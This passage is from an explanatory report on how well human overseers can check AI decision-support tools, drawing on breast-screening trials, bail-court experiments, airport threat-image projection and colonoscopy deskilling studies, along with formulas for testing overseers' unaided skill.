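The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader was suspicious, so when readers independently suspected more cases, it recalled more women and found more cancers. The English programme instead had further readers settle disagreements. When the first reader there recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed in 74.7 per cent of cases if the first decision was visible and in 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. If the second reader agreed to a recall, the case did not go to the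 further readers, who might have decided against it.

Knowing the first reader's decision influenced the English second readers only towards recall. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled about 2.3 per cent of women attending their first screening, whether or not she knew this. That fits the small drop in English recalls, but does not explain why Dutch readers found fewer cancers when they could see each other's decisions.

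The English evidence is also open to doubt because centres chose their own procedure. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions, although hiding a decision can hardly affect the person who has already made it. The first readers may have expected more or less scrutiny, or the centres may have differed in other ways. Results were similar at six centres that used both procedures.

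In Scottish breast cancer screening, second readers can choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The level of agreement had no detectable effect on cancer detection or recalls, but the study covered only 11 readers and did not count interval cancers. An AI reputed to be better than its overseer resembles the more experienced first reader in this study.

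### The hybrid confirmation tree

A procedure for combining human and AI judgements therefore has to specify what happens when they differ. The hybrid confirmation tree does this in three steps:

1. A human and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they give the same answer, it stands.
3. If they differ, a second human judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

The first step would fail if a chat system received the clinician's diagnosis along with the case, because its answer may follow hers. For a yes-or-no question, the AI's answer is overturned only when both humans independently reject it.

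*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with the usual practice of showing a person the AI's answer. It used 10 datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical (two on skin cancer and two on growths found in colonoscopies), and the others covered online reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and the prediction of rearrest. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI advice, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated the decision the tree would have produced, so nobody worked as a tie-breaker in practice.

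The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average. It needed a tie-breaker in 20 per cent of cases for expert colonoscopists and 49 per cent for people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. The tree therefore used the work of between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case on average, while the method it was compared with used one. A hospital could instead use that extra time to get a second opinion for people who had seen the advice, but the study did not test this.

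Even when people also received some form of AI explanation, the tree was more accurate than they were in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing, and so could not usefully break a tie.

The average gain conceals a serious weakness, which appears when the disagreements are divided by whether the AI was right:

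| When the first human and the AI disagreed | Tie-breaker in the tree | Person shown the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Sided with the AI when it was right** | 71% | 34% |
| **Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong** | 47% | 80% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which hurt when the AI was right and helped when it was wrong. The tie-breakers, who had no first answer to defend, were right in 71 per cent of the cases the AI got right and 47 per cent of the cases it got wrong. These rates would be about equal if human and AI errors were unrelated, so the gap suggests that cases that are hard for the AI are hard for people too.

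A rough calculation from the published averages shows what this means. In 1,000 cases, the first human disagrees with a correct AI answer about 210 times and with a wrong one about 130 times. The tie-breakers overturn 61 of the wrong answers and 61 of the correct ones, so the result is no more accurate than accepting the AI's answer every time. People who see the advice reject 104 wrong answers and 139 correct ones, and end up 35 correct decisions behind the AI. (These rounded averages give the tree a lead of 3.5 points instead of the 4.45 that the full analysis found.)

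So the tree is more accurate than showing the advice, but it catches fewer of the AI's errors. It results in 43 fewer useful overrides and 78 fewer harmful ones. That is a good trade unless a useful override prevents more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a harmful one causes, which might well be the case when the AI has missed a bleed.

How well the tree works depends largely on who breaks the ties. *Beyond AI advice* divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. When someone from the top third broke the ties, the tree beat showing the advice by 17 points for first judges from the bottom third and by 5.6 points for those from the top third. When someone from the bottom third broke them, the tree was between 1 and 3.3 points worse than showing the advice. Hospitals could therefore have junior doctors judge first and keep senior ones for the disagreements.

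The emergency doctor who cannot read scans is still not a useful first judge. Suppose he guesses, the AI is right in 90 per cent of 1,000 cases, and a radiologist who is right in 95 per cent decides the cases where they disagree. The doctor and the AI disagree in about 500 cases. The radiologist corrects about 47 of the AI's errors and introduces about 22 new ones, which raises accuracy to 92.5 per cent. But the doctor has only picked about 500 scans at random for the radiologist to read, which the hospital could have done without him.

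### When two humans stop adding accuracy

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the tree's accuracy. If each human is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, then

tree accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The second covers those where the AI is wrong and both humans are right, and the third those where the first human is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. With h = 0.75 and a = 0.90, this gives

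0.675 + 0.05625 + 0.16875 = 0.90.

The tree is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. In the thousand cases, the hospital would pay for 1,000 first readings and 300 tie-breaks and make no more correct decisions than if it had accepted every AI answer. If the errors overlap as in the less optimistic version, and the tie-breaker has the same strengths and weaknesses as the first human, the number of correct decisions falls to about 873.

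The exact tie at 90 per cent is a case of a general threshold, which follows by calculation from the published formula. Rearranging it gives

tree accuracy = a + h²(1 − a) − (1 − h)²a.

The second term is the AI's errors that both humans correct, and the third is its correct answers that both humans wrongly reject. The tree beats the AI only if the second term is larger than the third, which means that

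a ÷ (1 − a) < [h ÷ (1 − h)]².

If errors are independent, two equally accurate humans improve accuracy only if the AI's odds of being right are below the square of each human's odds. A human who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so two such humans help only if the AI's odds are below 9 to 1, which means it is right less than 90 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy of each human | AI accuracy above which the tree is worse than the AI alone |
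|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 75% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

The tree does best when humans and the AI are about equally good. If each is right in 80 per cent of cases, the tree is right in 89.6 per cent. Once the AI has passed the threshold, it is more likely to be right than two humans who both disagree with it, so letting them overrule it lowers accuracy. Adding humans raises the threshold. Three humans who agree can outweigh an AI whose odds of being right are up to the cube of each human's odds. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, with odds of 49 to 1, four humans who are each right 75 per cent of the time would all have to disagree with it to outweigh its answer.

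However, the formula ignores how confident the human is in each judgement. A radiologist is more likely than usual to be right when she can point to a bleed, and less likely when she hesitates. If her confidence reliably predicts her accuracy, a hospital could record it and let her overrule a more accurate AI when she is sure.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, it was more accurate than a majority vote of three humans, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

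Overall accuracy can mislead where most cases are negative, as in screening, so the formula has to be applied separately to people with and without the disease. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, and counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI found 54.1 per cent of the cancers, and first readers found 43.7 per cent. The AI correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of women without cancer, and first readers cleared 95.2 per cent. If the tree used two such readers and all errors were independent, it would find 45.7 per cent of the cancers and correctly clear 99.2 per cent of women without cancer. It would make more correct decisions overall than the AI but miss more cancers.

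Berger and colleagues describe a way to manage this trade-off. Most AI systems give a probability, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which it counts as positive. If the threshold is so low that the AI always reports cancer, a woman goes home only when both humans clear her. If it is so high that the AI never reports cancer, the hospital recalls her only when both humans are suspicious. Hospitals can choose any threshold in between, so a hospital that fears missed bleeds can lower its threshold without retraining anyone.

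### What readers saw in the Swedish trial

The largest randomised test of AI in breast screening did not keep human and AI judgements separate. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to screening with the AI system Transpara or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers and standard reading 73.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

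*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the AI software Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. Radiologists could see the score throughout, both in their list of cases and on the screen with the image. For higher scores, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to switch them on at the end of the reading.

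| Risk score | What the AI showed | Number of radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Score throughout | One |
| 8–9 | Score throughout, marks at the end | One |
| 10 | Score throughout, marks at the end | Two |
| Highest 1% | The same, with a special flag and an instruction to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | Two |

The radiologist therefore searched the image without marks to draw her eye, as in the human-first order, but she already knew how suspicious the AI had rated it. Her reading was independent only of the AI's judgment about where a problem might be. The published procedure doesn't mention recording her opinion separately before she turned on the marks.

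The comparison group did not have two independent readers either. Lång and colleagues explain that in both groups' double readings, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden. The 73.8 per cent therefore comes from one reading and a second that the first may have influenced. If the Dutch comparison is any guide, two radiologists who could not see each other's decisions might have found more.

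Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores to make use of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists who knew the risk to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. They also warned that if AI proves safe, radiologists may rely on it too much over time.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it depends on the cancers found at screening as well as those missed. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Many of these were small invasive cancers that early treatment may help, but some might never have caused harm. The trial also took place at a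 single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists.

### What the trial means for independence

The trial is evidence against the claim that a human check must be independent to be part of a good system. AI-supported screening found more cancers with no more false alarms, and it needed 44 per cent fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692). The trial cannot show that independence is worthless, because neither group had it. But a hospital that rejected this design on principle would have to explain to its patients why it preferred a procedure that might find fewer cancers.

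Some evidence also suggests that the radiologists were doing more than approving the AI's findings. In the first 80,000 women, the AI flagged 490 examinations as being in the highest 1 per cent of risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 (72 per cent) had cancer. If they had recalled every flagged woman, about 28 per cent of those recalled would have had cancer. The radiologists knew which examinations the AI had flagged and had instructions to recall, but they still dismissed most of the flags. These figures do not show how many cancers they dismissed along with the false alarms.

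The low scores are more worrying. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. There may have been little to find, or a low score may have made them look less carefully. In that second case, the score would have anchored them when only one person was checking. A radiologist who read those images without the score would have been a more informative check, but measuring how much more would take many readings, since only about one in 5,000 found a cancer.

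Other screening studies have hidden the AI's opinion from the radiologists. In one of them, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination, and a high AI score sent it to a consensus discussion even if neither had been suspicious. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this found more cancers than ordinary double reading. One radiologist combined with the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The gain is much smaller than in MASAI, but the studies used different systems and comparisons, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of independence.

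A British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, came closer to the confirmation tree. It replaced the second reader with AI for 50,000 past examinations and had 22 readers settle 8,732 cases that needed a decision. Screening with AI was no worse than screening with two human readers, within a margin of 5 percentage points, and took less work. The readers who settled disagreements removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancer appeared later.

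The GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used the AI only to add recalls. Two readers, and a third if necessary, reached a decision without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall and the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again and could see the regions the AI had marked as suspicious. This design keeps the human judgement independent until it is complete and then uses the AI's advice where it might reveal a missed cancer, but it requires all the human readings that MASAI saved.

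For a hospital that wants both, the cheapest change to the Swedish procedure would be to hide the AI's score from radiologists while still using it to decide how many of them read each image. The hospital would have to mix single and double readings in one list, since a separate list for high-risk cases would reveal their risk. Radiologists would lose the help that Lång and colleagues expected from knowing the risk, but the hospital would gain an independent reading of every mammogram at almost no extra cost. A trial that used the same AI in two randomly assigned groups, with the score hidden in one, would show whether knowing the score or reading independently is worth more.

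## Testing whether the overseer can still judge alone

A radiologist's licence and past approvals don't show how well she reads scans without the AI. An auditor can test this by withholding the AI's advice in a random share of cases, seeding errors (recommendations he knows to be wrong) to see whether overseers catch them, or recording each overseer's judgement before and after she sees the advice. It makes sense to run the tests in that order. Withholding advice shows what overseers can do alone, seeding errors shows whether they still do it when they see advice, and recording changes in their judgement helps to explain any gap between the two.

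### Withholding the advice in random cases

Hospitals that show the advice first can use the random sample suggested earlier as this test, if the auditor compares decisions in the sampled cases with decisions in the rest. Doctors should not choose the sample themselves, because they would probably choose the easy scans.

The most careful example comes from American courts. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in sequence, and staff gave the judge the PSA only in even-numbered cases. The judge then either released the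 person on a signed promise to return or required cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trial using potential outcomes, meaning what would happen in the same case under each possible choice. Each case has a potential decision without the score (H0) and one with it (H1), and the trial reveals only one of them. Each case also has a potential outcome under release, which is whether the person would be rearrested. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns what would have happened without it, so nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

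Random assignment solves part of it. Since chance determined which cases came with a score, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups. The judge either releases such a person, which researchers can observe, or demands unnecessary bail, which they can't. If the score raises the observed share by 2 points, it must have lowered the unobserved share by 2 points. The effect of the score on the judge's error rate is therefore

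(change in the share released and rearrested) − (change in the share released and not rearrested).

In the 2020 analysis, for example, the judge decided 943 cases without the score, releasing 211 people who were later rearrested and 494 who were not. With the score, the judge decided 948 cases, releasing 202 people who were later rearrested and 503 who were not. The share of people released and later rearrested fell by 1.07 percentage points, and the share released and not rearrested rose by 0.67, so the judge made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. But the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points in either direction.

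The latest version of the analysis, which uses slightly updated data on the same 1,891 first arrests, also found no significant change in accuracy, although the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the score was visible. Following the recommendations alone would have been harsher than the judge's decisions and led to more unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of the method because the data cover only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

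The method falls short for the ability reading because it measures how much the score changes the error rate, but not the error rate itself. Unnecessary bail decisions stay hidden in both groups. On the 2020 counts, the judge's accuracy without the score could be anywhere from 52 to 78 per cent, depending on how many of the 238 bail decisions were unnecessary. A hospital would have the same problem if it followed up only the patients in whom the radiologist had found something. It could avoid this by following up everyone in the sample, or by using old scans for which it already knows the correct answers.

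Withholding the advice also can't show how many individual decisions it changed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full counts. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with the score in view and 69.9 per cent without it, so the high agreement isn't by itself evidence of deference. These totals are possible whether the score changed 5 per cent of decisions or 51 per cent, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

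The comparison can mislead in other ways too. The Dane County judge saw the score in about half of all cases and may have learned from it, which could have affected the decisions made without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reallocates the trial's cases to simulated judges to examine how such reactions to an experiment could distort its result. The printout also summarized the person's criminal history, so withholding it removed a convenient source of that information along with the advice. An overseer also always knows when the advice is missing. A radiologist who sees a blank where the tool's result should be may read that scan with unusual care, in which case the test fairly measures her ability but not her usual performance.

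People must also agree on what counts as a better decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses another PSA trial, in four Utah counties, where the judges were harsher than the recommendations. They demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of cases without the score and 46.1 per cent with it. Whether this drop was an improvement depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a new crime, and the researchers reach different verdicts when they weight the two differently. Head scans are simpler because everyone agrees that the radiologist should find the bleed.

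### Inserting errors on purpose

A radiologist who reads scans well with the AI switched off may still approve whatever it shows her. To test for this, the auditor makes the tool report that a scan is clear when he knows it shows a bleed, and sees whether she objects.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14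 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20.

The physicians with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases where their advice was sound, they were still right in about 62 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Some may have caught the error, and others may never have looked at the advice.

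The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of this was unaided ability. The wrong advice did no harm if the physicians would have got 62 per cent of those cases right alone, but it did a lot of harm if they would have got 90 per cent right. An auditor who has already run the withholding test will know which figure is closer. A tool that is wrong half the time is also unusual, and physicians who notice several bad recommendations in an hour may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward.

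Airports have used seeding for much longer. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing Threat Image Projection, which displays fictitious guns and other threats in X-ray images of baggage. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

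Screeners receive no AI advice in this test, so it measures something close to unaided detection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of data from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. Screeners' scores predicted their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that seeding measures a real skill, even though screeners in an earlier survey judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

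Scores based on about 100 fictitious threats per screener had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 threats and reaching 0.9 about 390. At this airport, where 2.9 per cent of bags contained a fictitious threat, a screener would see 390 of them in about 13,000 bags.

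A hospital that copied the airports' test would need to change the scoring. Airports usually count only the share of fictitious items that a screener detects, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 per cent. An overseer who rejected every recommendation would likewise catch every seeded error, so the auditor also has to count how often the overseer rejects correct advice.

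Seeding errors also changes the behaviour being measured. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and airports project images of threats onto baggage scans partly to counteract this. If a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the hospital seeds errors in another 3 per cent, the radiologist encounters four times as many errors as before and will probably be more alert. Patients benefit from this while the seeding continues. A hospital that seeds errors for a month and then stops should expect its radiologists to do worse afterwards than they did in the test.

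An overseer may also recognise a flaw and approve the recommendation anyway. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed both equally often. By Goldman's test, their agreement was therefore no evidence that a recommendation came from the fair system.

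They may still have been able to see the problem. The experiment paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately, at about 92 per cent compared with 85. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and a test of unaided ability would not detect it.

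### Recording the first judgement and the switch

In the third test, the overseer records her judgement, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes her answer. The informative cases are those where the advice contradicts her. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well she tells right advice from wrong (d′) and of her response bias (c), which is her tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality.

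Let H be the share of correct contrary advice that she accepts, and F the share of wrong contrary advice that she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means that she accepts good and bad advice equally often. A positive c means that she leans towards rejecting advice.

In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, people accepted correct contrary advice 34 per cent of the time and wrong contrary advice 20 per cent of the time. This gives

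d′ = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43
c = −½ (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63.

The table shows whether the low discrimination or the bias towards rejection matters more. It uses the earlier estimate that in 1,000 cases a person disagrees with a correct AI answer about 210 times and with a wrong one about 130 times. Discrimination stays at 0.43 and only the bias changes, except in the last row.

| How people respond to contrary advice | Accept when correct | Accept when wrong | Right decisions in the 340 disagreements |
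|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 175 |
| No bias either way | 58% | 42% | 199 |
| The best possible bias | 91% | 82% | 215 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 210 |

Encouraging people to accept more advice would help a good deal. But even with the best possible bias, they would make only about five more correct decisions per 1,000 than the AI alone, while accepting four-fifths of its errors in these disagreements. An organisation that wants its overseers to work as a check has to improve their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

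*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that total accuracy can hide such differences. In the thousand cases from earlier, an overseer who makes 60 useful overrides and 45 harmful ones gets 915 decisions right. An overseer who makes 20 useful overrides and 5 harmful ones also gets 915 right, but lets through 40 more of the AI's errors. If those errors are missed bleeds, a hospital should greatly prefer the first overseer.

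Auditors need to check how a report defines a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts a corrected error as a hit, whereas the calculation above counts an accepted piece of good advice. Switching conventions leaves d′ at 0.43 but changes c from 0.63 to −0.63. The formulas also fail if an overseer catches every error in a short test, because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 per cent.

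Recording a first judgement changes how people treat the advice, as it did with Fogliato's radiologists, so the switches are weak evidence of how people treat advice they see immediately. Comparisons between people can also mislead, because each person is tested only on the cases where they disagreed with the AI. A weak reader disagrees with many correct recommendations on easy cases, while a strong one disagrees mostly on hard cases. Their d′ values therefore come from different sets of cases, and the auditor should give both readers the same scans before deciding which handles advice better.

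### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether skill has declined from one period to the next. He needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each period, where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The number 7.85 gives him an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, which researchers observed in colonoscopies without AI after doctors had begun working with it, he needs about 820 cases per period. With 100 cases per period, he could reliably detect only a drop of about 16 points, to below 13 per cent.

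Head scans are harder to test, because only scans with a bleed show whether a doctor can find one. Detecting a fall from 90 to 84 per cent would take about 490 bleeds per period. If one scan in twenty has a bleed, the doctor would need to read 9,800 scans unaided. At ten a day, this would take about four working years, too long for the result to be of much use. Twenty radiologists could together read that many in ten weeks. Even ten weeks is optimistic, because the formula treats all readings as unrelated, while one person's readings tend to resemble each other.

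The auditor can save time by assembling old scans, half of them with bleeds. This makes the test more like an examination, because bleeds are more common than usual and the doctor knows she is being marked. The result for one doctor is also still imprecise. If she catches 24 of 30 seeded errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent, so the hospital can't tell whether she is mediocre or excellent. But a small test can identify someone who lacks the skill altogether. An emergency doctor who catches 3 of 30 almost certainly has a true rate below 30 per cent.

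These limits determine which reading of counterfactual independence an auditor can test, and at what level:

| | A group of overseers | One overseer | A single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Yes, if the correct answers become known | Roughly; a short test reveals only a large deficit | No, because one case can't establish a success rate |
| **Same conclusion** | Only a range for how many decisions the advice changed | Only a range, and a less certain one | No, because H0 and H1 can't both be observed as they would normally occur |
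| **Procedure** | Yes, from the software's records | Yes | Yes, although the record can't show that she tried |

A hospital can therefore justify claiming that its radiologists, as a group, still find 90 per cent of bleeds without the tool, but not that the radiologist who signed a particular report would have reached the same conclusion alone.

### Gaming the tests

People whose jobs depend on a score have a reason to raise it without improving the skill it is meant to measure. If a hospital rewards radiologists for catching seeded errors, they can catch more by rejecting more advice, including correct advice. Radiologists may also recognize archived scans by an old date or an unfamiliar image format, and may warn each other about them.

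Managers can game the tests more easily than overseers can, because they choose the cases. A hospital that wants to impress a regulator can plant obvious errors that nearly everyone will catch. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictitious threats were sufficient only when the images were hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90 per cent. Someone outside the department should therefore choose the cases, match their difficulty to the AI's real errors, and publish the rate of harmful overrides as well as the rate of errors caught.

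Overseers will also behave differently if they know about the tests. The airport screeners knew the system was monitoring their detection. Keeping the programme secret would produce more natural behaviour, but staff would probably lose trust once they found out, and it could work only once. It seems better to announce that seeded errors exist without revealing when they will appear. The test then measures how radiologists perform when they know some of the tool's results are deliberately wrong, and the hospital should keep seeding errors so that this remains true.

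### Seeding errors in live cases

Airports can add fictitious guns to live screening fairly safely because the gun disappears when the screener reports it, and a second look at the bag takes little time. Planting a false "clear" on a real patient's scan is far more dangerous. If the radiologist approves it and the software fails to stop her report, a patient with a bleed may go home. A false report of a bleed could lead to unnecessary treatment. Even if the software works perfectly, a patient may have to wait while a doctor deals with an error the hospital planted.

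A hospital should normally put archived scans into the radiologist's list under invented names, so that nobody's treatment depends on her answer. The test takes up some of her time, and the hospital has to allow for this in her workload. Courts and banks should use closed files. A false risk score in a live bail hearing could put someone in jail, which no more accurate staff assessment would justify.

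Even if the seeded errors appear only in archived cases, a radiologist who knows about them may mistake a real error for another test and treat it casually, which puts real patients at risk. The software should reveal each seeded error as soon as she has responded, as airport systems do when a screener presses the button. Until then, the hospital should treat every objection as real.

### Whether the law should require such tests

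While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it wrongly assumed human oversight would work. The article recommended that the Act require randomised controlled trials of oversight as part of the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems. It added that if a trial showed that overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but does not require such trials.

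*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains why it is hard to choose between checklists and experiments. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, but neither proves that the staff catch errors. Experiments can prove it, but they need specialists, their results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. It also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

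A trial before a system enters the market would help compare interfaces and could stop a product that misleads nearly everyone. But it would be a poor test of counterfactual independence, because the developer would run it with recruited participants. The relevant skill is that of a particular hospital's staff, and it may fade after the hospital buys the system. The deployer should therefore have a duty to test for that skill for as long as it uses the system.

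Such a duty would be reasonable for organisations that handle many cases and later learn the correct answers. They could withhold the advice in a small random sample of cases and report the results for the whole department every year. Small hospitals could pool their results to get enough cases. The same rule would not suit recruitment, where there are no agreed correct answers. A legislator could still require employers to test whether overseers follow a system known to be discriminatory. The experiment with 1,411 professionals showed that they did, and it needed no list of correct hires.

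## Whether unaided skill survives routine AI use

A radiologist who finds 90 per cent of bleeds without an AI tool this year may find fewer unaided after another year of using it. The lower score could mean that she has lost some of her skill, or that she still has it but tries less hard because she is used to having help. A younger colleague's low score could mean that he never learned the skill. A test with the AI switched off gives the same low score in all three cases, even though they need different remedies.

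*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clear case of skill loss from a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila. The study looked at accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People in that position need retraining and then enough practice to keep what they relearn.

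Trainees who rely on AI may never learn to reason through a diagnosis themselves. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran raised this concern in the Guardian in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese report on their article, they think that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, but one who never learned may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out and learn from the embarrassment. Now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list. Rachael Bedard, a doctor who uses AI all the time, has the same worry in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). Unlike her students, she learned the work before the tools arrived. The remedy for trainees is to do enough cases alone before they start relying on help.

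Retraining would not help a radiologist who can still read scans but has stopped searching them carefully. Her performance might recover as soon as she believed that nobody else would catch a missed bleed. A hospital can give her a reason to search carefully by planting errors in the AI's output or by having her record her own reading before she sees the AI's.

### Poland: a fall within three months

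Researchers have studied this question most closely in colonoscopy, where doctors already track their results. An endoscopist passes a camera through the colon and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

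Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that switched on or off automatically depending on the date. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations done with the AI off (22.4 per cent). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

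In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* more cautiously classes it as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a design open to confounding.

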